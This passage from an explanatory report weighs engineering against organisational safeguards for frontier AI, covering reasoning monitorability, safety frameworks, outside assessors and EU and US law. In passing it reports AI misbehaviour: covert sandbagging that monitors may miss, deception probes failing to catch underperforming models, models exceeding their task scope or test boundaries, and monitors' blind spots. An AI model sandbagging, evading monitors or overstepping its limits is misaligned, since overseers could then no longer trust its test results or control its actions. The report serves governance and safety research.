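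In November the company published a broader study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). It found that models do more without written reasoning as their underlying text prediction improves, and that some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning, whereas in the March tests reinforcement learning had reduced that control more than tenfold. The study does not establish how much each cause contributed to Astra's decline, but it weakens the case that intelligence alone was responsible. OpenAI expects models' reasoning to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

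The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Davies and Bearman note that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models but still considers the reasoning legible and informative.

### Will models keep reasoning in text?

The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether models that reason in their activations will replace models that reason in text. Reasoning in text forces a model to squeeze its intermediate results into one token at a time, and removing that limit could make models faster or more capable. Davies and Bearman know of no frontier model confirmed to have abandoned text reasoning, but researchers have built models that reason without it.

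A looped model is an intermediate case. It runs its activations through some of the same layers several times before producing a token, so it can do more computation between written words. Media reports that Astra uses such a design caused alarm in September. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard.

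Early tests suggest that looping does not immediately destroy monitorability. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports results for two small models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, that ran their layers four, six or eight times. In stress tests, extra loops made the reasoning less informative on questions about logic, science and engineering, but scores on five other tasks stayed fairly stable. These results are weak evidence about frontier models, because models this small may not reason silently well enough for looping to matter much.

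Redwood Research proposes that companies publish independently verified figures for the "opaque serial depth" of their models, including unreleased ones. Opaque serial depth is roughly how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do without showing it. Outside checkers could verify the figures by interviewing employees and giving them a confidential way to report false claims, without having to see the models' designs.

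### Is it enough to watch what models do?

If written reasoning becomes less useful, developers can still monitor a model's actions, since a model cannot delete a database without issuing a command to delete it. They can also block suspicious actions, reverse them or ask the model to try again. According to the commentary, the action-only monitors in OpenAI's tests worked better on Astra than on earlier models, which gives this approach some support.

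The experts AISI interviewed were divided on whether this would be enough. A model's actions reveal little when it is sandbagging, and OpenAI says it probably could not reliably catch Astra sandbagging covertly. In the study of looped models, monitors that saw only actions also scored much lower overall than those that could read the reasoning. On one judgement task, the action-only monitoring score for the smaller model fell from 93 to 32 per cent as the number of loops rose from four to eight, while the score for the larger model stayed above 95 per cent.

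Monitoring a model's actions is therefore a reasonable main defence where harm is visible and reversible. It is a poor substitute for readable reasoning when a developer is testing what a model can do, because the decision to release the model may depend on that test. OpenAI is studying monitors that read a model's activations, but in AISI's earlier audit, deception probes missed one of the two models that were deliberately underperforming.

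For now, developers can at least report how monitorable their models are. Davies and Bearman checked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind against their five indicators and found that none reported all five, although each indicator had appeared in at least one company's disclosures. They hope that publication will embarrass companies that let monitorability decline and reassure companies that their competitors are also making sacrifices to preserve it. The first case, Astra, is discouraging because OpenAI disclosed the decline in the model's monitorability, attracted heavy criticism and released the model anyway.

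## What do organisational measures do, and what does the law require?

Organisational measures determine who makes decisions about AI risk, what they must know first and how anyone finds out if they were wrong. Engineering can provide evidence for these decisions, but people have to make them. For example, OpenAI's tests showed that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and the company then had to decide whether that was reason enough to hold the model back.

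### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. OpenAI's policy on biological weapons shows how they work:

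1. The company describes a threat, such as a novice using the model to make a known biological weapon.
2. It sets thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could meaningfully help someone with only basic relevant training, and "Critical" if, for example, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.
3. Staff test new models against the thresholds.
4. A model at "High" needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at "Critical" needs them during development too, even if the company has no plans to release it.

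The company therefore chooses its response before it has a finished product and a launch date to defend.

All twelve policies include safeguards on released models and some form of accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine give conditions for halting a release. Only seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. Without that commitment, a careless test can wrongly place a dangerous model below the threshold, so none of the later steps happen.

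The developers xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores to define their thresholds. These scores are easy to check but may measure the wrong ability. Microsoft prefers descriptions in words because they are more flexible, but they leave more to the judgement of whoever applies them.

Reaching a threshold usually leads to more safeguards rather than a halt. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both models reach "Critical" for cybersecurity. Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that reaches "High" for AI self-improvement. OpenAI released both models with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. The framework had some effect, since the company tested for these abilities, published the results and added protection. But OpenAI decided for itself that the protection was sufficient, and Mowshowitz doubts that its precautions on self-improvement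 would be enough when they mattered most.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy implied that the company would temporarily stop training more powerful models if their abilities outpaced its safety procedures. Anthropic (2026) dropped that pledge in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026. METR's comparison had counted the old version among eight policies that set conditions for halting development, so its count was out of date within three months.

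Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause was competition. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". According to Mint's *Guardrails off for Anthropic*, the company also said that US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that federal discussion of safety had made little progress.

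The argument is reasonable up to a point, because if several companies are about to build equally dangerous models, a pause by one removes only part of the danger. But a pledge to pause matters most when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, so a company that drops its pledge because of competition does so when outsiders most wanted it to hold.

Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the pledge. He still considers the change a broken promise, because people had relied on the pledge, and expects it to make future agreements between companies harder. Karnofsky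 is right about the text, but this supports the wider point that a company can rewrite a voluntary rule whenever it no longer wants to follow it.

In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on risk. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records one goal that it met almost three months early, in October 2026. The goal was to build an internal system that could match all the participants in its bug bounty combined at finding jailbreaks. This is useful progress, but Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had met it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the new documents but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, but worries that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

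Mowshowitz credits the earlier policy with stronger safeguards at Anthropic, similar frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and laws in California and New York that built on the idea. The policy did not produce agreement on how dangerous particular models were, especially in biology.

Anthropic still chose to pause nine months after dropping the pledge. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent, so investors did not punish the pause in this case, though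 rumours of a technical breakthrough were also circulating that weekend.

Anthropic's pause shows that a company can slow down without having promised to. But nobody outside Anthropic could have counted on it, and a promise also lets competitors and governments know what a company will do and plan around it.

### Who can stop a release?

A framework needs someone with the authority to apply it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews threats and safeguards. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that the group's chair serves for one year, which the company says balances experience with fresh perspectives. The group advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision, and a board committee can review that decision.

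Companies sometimes stop releases. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release its next Astra model after the model failed to stay within the scope of its tasks. That case does not show what would happen if an advisory group wanted to stop a release and the chief executive did not.

Separating the people who build a model from those who check it is meant to help with this. Builders know the model best, but their success usually depends on releasing it. A separate team is freer to look for reasons to delay release, as long as its pay, promotion and access to information do not depend on the builders.

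The weakness is that the same company employs both the checkers and the people they check. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, known for early work on adversarial training, from his job as head of its Preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks. His successor left the role within a year, and OpenAI spread the team's work across several other teams. The new arrangement may work just as well, but the checkers could not prevent the change.

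Giving someone the title of checker is not enough to make them independent, as an example from aviation shows. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do some of its certification work on Boeing's own aircraft. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure. A committee of the US House of Representatives cited the survey in its 2020 report on the 737 MAX, after two crashes of that aircraft had killed 346 people. The survey does not prove that pressure caused the crashes.

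Nolan reports that Anthropic had already assigned dozens of technical employees from its model-building teams to safety and security, and is now moving more than 100 others. These employees will know where problems are likely to be, but some may have to judge systems that they or their friends built.

### Staff training

A trained employee can notice that a test result makes no sense, or that a planned change would break a safety rule, and tell someone who can act. To prevent a mistake like OpenAI's accidental grading of its models' reasoning, engineers would also have to learn to spot a faulty reward pathway.

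There seems to be no good before-and-after study of safety training at an AI developer. Some of the best evidence comes from surgery. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily et al., 2010) compared 74 US veterans' hospitals that had trained their surgical teams with 34 that had not yet trained theirs. Staff learned to hold briefings, use checklists and speak up when they saw a problem, and the hospitals received follow-up coaching. Annual surgical mortality fell by 18 per cent in the trained hospitals and by 7 per cent in the others.

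The researchers did not assign hospitals at random, so other differences may explain part of the gap. The programme also changed what teams did before every operation, and a single lecture or online course is unlikely to have the same effect. Surgical teams also repeat similar operations and soon learn how the patient is doing, whereas an AI engineer may work with a new model every few months and never find out about a mistake.

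Training can also fail for reasons unrelated to its content. People forget it, new staff start work before they receive it, and a well-trained person may skip a check to meet a deadline.

### Incident reporting

In December 1974 an airliner descended too early while approaching an airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at other airlines.

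The United States then created a confidential reporting system for aviation. Pilots send reports to NASA, which removes their names, and the regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report promptly. Both features deal with the main weakness of incident reporting, which is that people keep quiet if they could lose their job over a report.

An AI developer can record everything its models do, but competitors cannot learn from its mistakes if the logs stay on its own servers. Publicity about one incident can prompt other companies to disclose similar problems. ITPro describes a "wave of admissions" after the Hugging Face attack in the summer of 2026. Those companies might have reported earlier if they could have done so in confidence.

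It is hard to measure how much reporting helps, because a rise in reports may mean that systems are becoming more dangerous or that people have become more willing to report. Someone also has to read the reports and work out which ones matter. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists this sorting of incident information among the main decisions California faces in applying its new law.

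### Whistleblower protection

Ordinary incident reporting depends on the company agreeing that something went wrong. Whistleblower protection helps when an employee thinks something went wrong but the managers disagree.

Contracts can stop employees from speaking out. OpenAI once had clauses that required employees to remain silent and allowed the company to take back their stock options. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it removed the clauses in May 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

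A more recent dispute shows that much can remain unclear after such clauses are removed. In 2026 OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that the stated reason was inappropriately sharing information while working with an outside organisation. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, was the company's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI may have had good grounds, since employees who work with outsiders can still breach confidentiality, but other employees now have a reason to tell outside assessors as little as possible.

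### Disclosure and outside assessment

Disclosure lets outsiders compare companies and notice when one changes its practices. Its main weakness is that the company chooses what to reveal. For example, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* records that OpenAI gave no information about the main sources of its licensed training data. A company can also describe its safeguards accurately but be wrong about how well they work.

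From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has since fixed those that affected safeguards in use, but the assessors had not verified the fixes. The outside review found problems that the company had missed, which is some of the most direct evidence that any organisational measure works.

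Outside assessors can rarely stop a release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to its *Scheming research*. Anthropic released the model anyway. Assessors may also lack time. METR staff and another researcher had six days on site when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than their own.

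The Frontier Model Forum adds that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, so a rule requiring them could create more demand than good assessors can meet. Testing also carries risks. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries during tests by two outside partners, because of how the tests were set up and what the newer models could do.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

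In September 2026 Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI, matching a pledge by Anthropic. In November the company announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | Task | What it may see | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected public and unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and records of flagged behaviour | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which employees they may speak to |
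| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Versions of the model from that run, with transcripts and monitoring records | METR sets its own priorities within the run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is still under discussion |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, their raw chains of thought and selected tests | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |
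| Goodfire | Read models' internal activity to monitor training and fix problems | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Critics say this is much less than Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects to the narrow scope of the work. She says only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that a company cannot have the final say over an independent investigation of itself.

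In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task is narrower than METR had proposed.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can request an official statement about things they have learned informally. Companies have a legitimate concern that assessors could take trade secrets to a rival, but a confidentiality agreement would deal with much of it without OpenAI having to choose whom the assessors meet. That choice matters because employees often know which questions an outsider has failed to ask.

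Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which may be the most important gap. They will mostly examine models, tests and monitors. An outsider with access to internal messages would be well placed to see whether staff follow the rules.

The terms are still better than those of the summer pilot in one respect: readers should at least be able to see where evidence is missing. METR and Redwood could not independently reveal what OpenAI had removed from their public summary. Transluce can report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, and its full findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work.

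### What European law requires

OpenAI linked its agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the US government and leading AI companies. The European Union (EU), by contrast, has binding rules. Its AI Act sets the strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that depends mainly on how people use a system. This category includes software for choosing job applicants or judging whether someone can repay a loan.

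| Article | What the provider of a high-risk system must do | Does the duty concern the system or the company? |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Company, though it leads to changes in the system |
| 13, transparency | Make the system clear enough for its users to interpret its output, and supply instructions | Both |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Achieve an appropriate level of each, including resistance to hostile inputs and tampering with training data | System |
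| 17, quality management | Keep written procedures for design, testing, incident reporting and accountability | Company |

Article 9 follows nearly the same order as the hierarchy of controls. Providers must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. They must then add controls for the risks that remain, and finally give information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that use the system. Those organisations must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so staff training is a legal duty for them.

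These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even once they apply, technical standards will be needed to define the "appropriate" level of robustness that Article 15 requires.

A frontier model is not automatically high-risk in this sense, but separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. All providers must keep technical documentation. Providers of the most capable models must also test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

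A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies. METR quotes the code's rule that thresholds must be measurable and that at least one must lie beyond what the model can already do, so that a company always has a next threshold to watch for.

The code covers most of the organisational measures described above. Signatories assign responsibility for risk within the company, tell staff each year about their whistleblower policy and do not retaliate against people who use it. They bring in qualified outside evaluators for the most capable models, with some exceptions. They report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. They agree not to proceed with a model if they find its risks unacceptable. This commitment restores part of what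 Anthropic removed from its own policy, and no single company can rewrite the code. Each company first judges for itself which risks are acceptable, but the Commission can question that judgement.

### What US state laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must do the following:

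- write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks
- publish a report when they release a new frontier model, with a summary of their risk assessments and of any part that outside evaluators played
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury
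- give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company

Almost all of these duties concern the company. SB 53 sets no minimum level of robustness and does not require a model's reasoning to be readable. A developer with a weak filter could comply fully if it described its approach honestly and followed its own framework.

The duty to follow the framework makes a voluntary promise enforceable. A company that breaks a published commitment may now face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which the state's attorney general can seek in court. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The EU's maximum for general-purpose models is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The state law lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30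 days, so it would have made a change like Anthropic's more visible but would not have prevented it.

SB 53 protects employees responsible for dealing with serious safety risks if they report a substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to act. That list does not include outside assessors or journalists. An employee who speaks to an embedded assessor without permission may therefore have less protection than one who reports directly to the attorney general.

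Singer and colleagues defend this light approach as a way to produce evidence. AI changes so quickly that detailed rules could soon be out of date, but waiting for certainty could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and gives the government some means of checking their claims. The researchers think California still needs more capable assessors and better information about serious incidents. They say SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in Illinois (SB 315) and New York. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the usual incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours.

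California requires developers to disclose whether they used outside assessment, but does not require the assessment itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation that would go further by requiring risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators embedded in the companies. He says that Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators voluntarily. Without such a law, the company remains free to end the arrangement.

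## Which kind of measure reduces risk more?

A fair comparison would test an engineering measure and an organisational one against the same risk, with a measured baseline and a known cost. Suppose a developer wants to stop automated graders from reading its models' reasoning during training, as happened by accident at OpenAI. It could randomly assign some teams to use software that checks every grader, others to take a staff course, and the rest to continue as before. After a year it would count the faulty graders in each group and divide the number each measure prevented by its cost.

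There seems to be no published study of this kind for AI. Anthropic's work on filters comes closest, because it reports how often attacks succeed and how much computing and how many refusals the filters add. But those attacks are tests, and nobody knows how many real attackers the filters have stopped. Organisational measures usually lack even a baseline. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, for example, but their findings do not show how much more likely those weaknesses made an accident. The MIT AI Risk Initiative advises users of its data to keep the measures in its catalogue separate from evidence that they work.

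The remaining evidence consists of expert opinion, news reports about AI failures and studies of other workplaces.

### What experts expect

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures that a regulator could require of companies with the largest models. The experts rated how strongly they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together. Eight measures did well on both questions.

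| Measure | Kind | Experts who agreed (lowest and highest of the four risks) |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and sharing of security information | Organisational | 70–91% |
| Outside audits before release | Organisational | 62–87% |
| Risk assessment before release | Organisational | 70–86% |
| Filters on requests and answers | Engineering | 51–84% |
| Outside checks on a company's testing | Organisational | 63–83% |
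| Risk committees, internal audit and similar structures | Organisational | 59–79% |
| Risk limits set by a third party | Organisational | 51–78% |
| Whistleblower protection | Organisational | 66–75% |

Almost two-thirds of the experts included outside audits among their ten measures. Audits, incident reporting and pre-release risk assessment had particularly strong support across the groups of experts, from AI safety researchers to specialists in discrimination.

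Seven of the eight leading measures are organisational, but so are most of the 27 measures considered. By the definitions used here, only six are clearly engineering measures: data curation, training models to be harmless, training them to resist attacks, unlearning, limits on what a released model can do, and filters. Two others, on fine-tuning access and information security, mix the two kinds. A random draw of eight measures would include at most one of the six engineering measures about two times in five.

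The instructions also favoured organisational measures. Experts had to assume that the law required each measure, that the company carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. NIOSH ranks administrative controls low because they need continuing effort from people, but the experts had to assume that people would make that effort. The assumption favours technical measures such as filters less, because even a well-built filter can fail against a jailbreak its designers did not foresee. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may have overestimated how well some measures would work in practice.

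The percentages also don't show how much risk a measure would remove. If 90 per cent of experts think a measure would help a little and 60 per cent think another would help a lot, the first gets the higher score. Only a quarter of the 303 people invited completed the survey, and people from industry made up 17 per cent of those invited but 8 per cent of those who answered. The survey took place in August 2024, before Anthropic published the filter results described earlier.

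In their comments, many experts expected filters to work against weapons and cyberattacks, where harmful content is easier to define, but doubted they would do much about bias or threats to democracy. That probably explains why support for filters varied by 33 percentage points between risks, more than for any other leading measure, while support for whistleblower protection varied by only 9. But experts expected several organisational measures, including risk limits and emergency drills, to work better against concrete dangers than slow social harms too. How well defined the harm is may therefore matter more than whether a company uses a technical or an organisational measure.

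A larger survey gives some idea of how much difference all the measures could make together. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to estimate the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as over a million deaths or losses of over $100 billion. The experts considered one scenario in which companies and governments added no new measures against AI risks, and another in which they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

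| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

On these estimates, a reasonable effort would prevent roughly half of the expected catastrophes. But the survey did not specify what that effort would include, so its results don't show how much of the reduction would come from engineering and how much from organisation. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description short and accept that experts may have imagined different policies. The estimates are also beliefs rather than measured frequencies.

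Competition has the largest relative fall in the table, but no filter can stop companies from racing each other, so some experts presumably had laws or agreements in mind. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey, suggests that guardrails on models may not be enough to solve problems caused by competition or market concentration.

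### What organisations did after AI failures

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, collected 9,705 news articles from three databases of AI incidents. They used a language model to extract the actions people took in response, which it found in about 6,900 articles. The model then gave each article up to five labels from an extended version of the MIT taxonomy.

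Of the 23,994 labels, 9,629 (40 per cent) belonged to groups that the researchers had added for measures the original taxonomy did not cover. These measures include switching off a feature, suing, fining a company, compensating victims and investigating what went wrong. Lists of recommended measures concentrate on preventing harm, so it makes sense that they miss much of what happens afterwards.

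Despite its title, the study does not test what works. One of its new categories, "Avoidance & Denial", covers companies that deny responsibility or refuse to remove content. The researchers note that such responses aim to limit liability and do not directly reduce harm. The language model also extracted nine actions from an article about YouTube's app for children, which was "STILL showing disturbing videos" according to the headline. These actions included removing more than 50 channels, promising that thousands of people would flag content, and using machine learning to find the worst videos.

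News coverage also misrepresents how often companies use each kind of measure. Reporters hear about lawsuits and withdrawn products, but a company can improve a filter without telling anyone. If a measure prevents an incident, there is usually no article. Popchanovska and colleagues checked 300 of the classified texts by hand and found that changing the instructions to the language model altered each category's share by only 1 to 3 per cent. This suggests that the labels are fairly stable, but the data still omit measures that newspapers don't report.

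The same articles could support a better study. Researchers could find companies that had similar failures, separate those that changed the system from those that changed a procedure, and compare how often the failure came back in each group.

### Evidence from other workplaces

Workplace safety has better evidence because employers have counted injuries for decades. Dyreborg and colleagues (2022) reviewed about 100 studies in *Safety Interventions for the Prevention of Accidents at Work*. They concluded that engineering controls reduced accidents more than other measures, especially when workers did not have to decide whether to use them. Changing individual workers' behaviour was less effective than changing a whole group or organisation, and combined programmes worked well, particularly if they included engineering. These findings support NIOSH's ranking and suggest that staff training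 by itself is one of the weaker organisational measures.

Needle injuries in hospitals show that engineering and organisational measures can be hard to separate. A used needle can infect a nurse with HIV or hepatitis, and manufacturers have developed needles that retract or cover themselves after use. A US law passed in 2000 made clear that hospitals had to provide such devices. Phillips, Conaway and Jagger (2012) found that injuries in a group of hospitals fell by about 38 per cent in 2001, when the law took effect, and stayed well below the old level.

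The 38 per cent cannot meaningfully be divided between the safer needles, an engineering measure, and the law, an organisational one. Many hospitals would have kept the cheaper needles without the law, which would have had little to require if safer ones had not existed. The law also made hospitals record injuries and consult the staff who used the devices, which may have helped too.

However, these findings apply better to accidents with AI than to deliberate misuse, because most workplace hazards don't involve someone trying to defeat the protection. Some work also depends so heavily on judgement that there is no device to install. In the study of surgical teams described earlier, deaths fell faster in hospitals that had trained their staff.

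### The case for putting engineering first

People who would put engineering first can argue that engineering measures act every time, cover every user at once, and do not depend on anyone's attention, and that a developer can test them.

A filter applies the same threshold all day, while a tired reviewer may approve a request that she would have refused in the morning. But attackers can study a predictable filter and adapt. Suppose each attempt independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts then has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If the company bans the account after 20 attempts, the chance falls to 2 per cent. The ban can be automatic, but a participant in a workshop that Uuk and colleagues held before their survey thought restrictions on users were of little use because opening new accounts is too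 easy. The company may therefore also have to check who its customers are.

This is a good argument for updating filters and limiting attempts, but a weak one for relying on people instead, since human reviewers face the same attackers and can read far fewer requests. It also hardly applies to accidents, because users who don't want the harm have no reason to look for a way past the filter.

The claim about scale is that one change to a model affects everyone who uses it. Saeri and colleagues add that a single model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so a safeguard in the model can reduce several risks at once. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge safety from the model alone. Their example is a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may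 only say that a project deadline is close and ask the reader to click. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which is never shown to the model. A model that refused to write any such email would also have to refuse ordinary office emails.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right about phishing, and the same problem affects much of cybersecurity, where a defender and an attacker may ask for the same analysis of a program. Their argument is weaker for detailed instructions for making a biological weapon, which are dangerous in almost anyone's hands. They want most defences against misuse to sit outside the model, but many of those defences, such as email scanners that check links, are also engineering, so the argument favours organisational measures less than it may seem to. When whether the model should help depends on who is asking, the company needs identity checks or a programme for trusted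 users, and someone to decide who qualifies.

Engineering measures also need less attention from staff, but someone must choose to install them and keep them working. Epoch AI found that only 1.4 per cent of biological AI models, excluding frontier language models, have safeguards. For the rest, using an existing safeguard would help more than developing a better one that nobody adopts. Installed safeguards can also stop working, as when an early variant of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lost refusals.

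Defenders of engineering can reply that installing a safeguard takes one decision, while people must decide to follow a rule every time it applies. This advantage is real, but it is smaller for AI developers than for factories. A guard on a machine may last for years, whereas a developer may replace its model within months and has to check the safeguards again each time.

The claim about testing is perhaps the strongest. Anthropic's testers sent 198,000 queries to its final filter, and nobody could test a committee on that many release decisions. But safety tests may measure something other than safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined models' results on ability tests into one score and compared it with their results on safety tests. Many of the safety scores closely tracked general ability. A company could therefore report progress on safety when it had only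 built a more capable model, which might also be more dangerous.

Misleading scores are a serious problem for some tests but not all. In the public attack contest that AISI analysed, models' general ability explained little of the difference in how well they resisted attack. A developer can also avoid the problem by testing the same model with and without the safeguard, as Anthropic did with its 2025 filter. The possibility of misleading scores is a poor reason to prefer organisational measures, because they have no equivalent test.

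### Do better safeguards lead to riskier releases?

A safeguard can work as intended and still leave people in more danger if a company releases a riskier model because of it. Suppose an old model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year. A new model would have a 10 in 1,000 chance, but a safeguard cuts that by 80 per cent. If the company replaces the old model with the new one and its safeguard, the yearly risk doubles to 2 in 1,000.

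Economists have argued about a similar effect on the roads since 1975, when Sam Peltzman claimed that US car safety rules had not reduced deaths because better-protected drivers took more risks. Later findings have been more favourable to safety measures. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) found that US seat-belt laws reduced deaths, and they found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly.

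The worry is more plausible for AI companies than for drivers, because a developer explicitly considers its safeguards when deciding on a release, whereas a driver soon forgets the seat belt. Under OpenAI's framework, the company may sell a model that reaches the "High" threshold if its safeguards are adequate. Anthropic's broad block on biology queries allowed it to launch Claude Fable 5 without waiting for a more precise filter. That decision may have been reasonable, but it shows that a filter can lead to an earlier release.

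Organisational measures can have the same effect. A favourable audit may reassure a board as much as a good filter does, and some experts in the 2024 survey worried that risk assessments could become a way to justify training dangerous models. The remedy is to limit the risk that remains after all the safeguards, and to count the benefits of a release separately. A company that only requires its safeguards to be better than last year's can meet that requirement while the danger grows.

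### Comparison by type of risk

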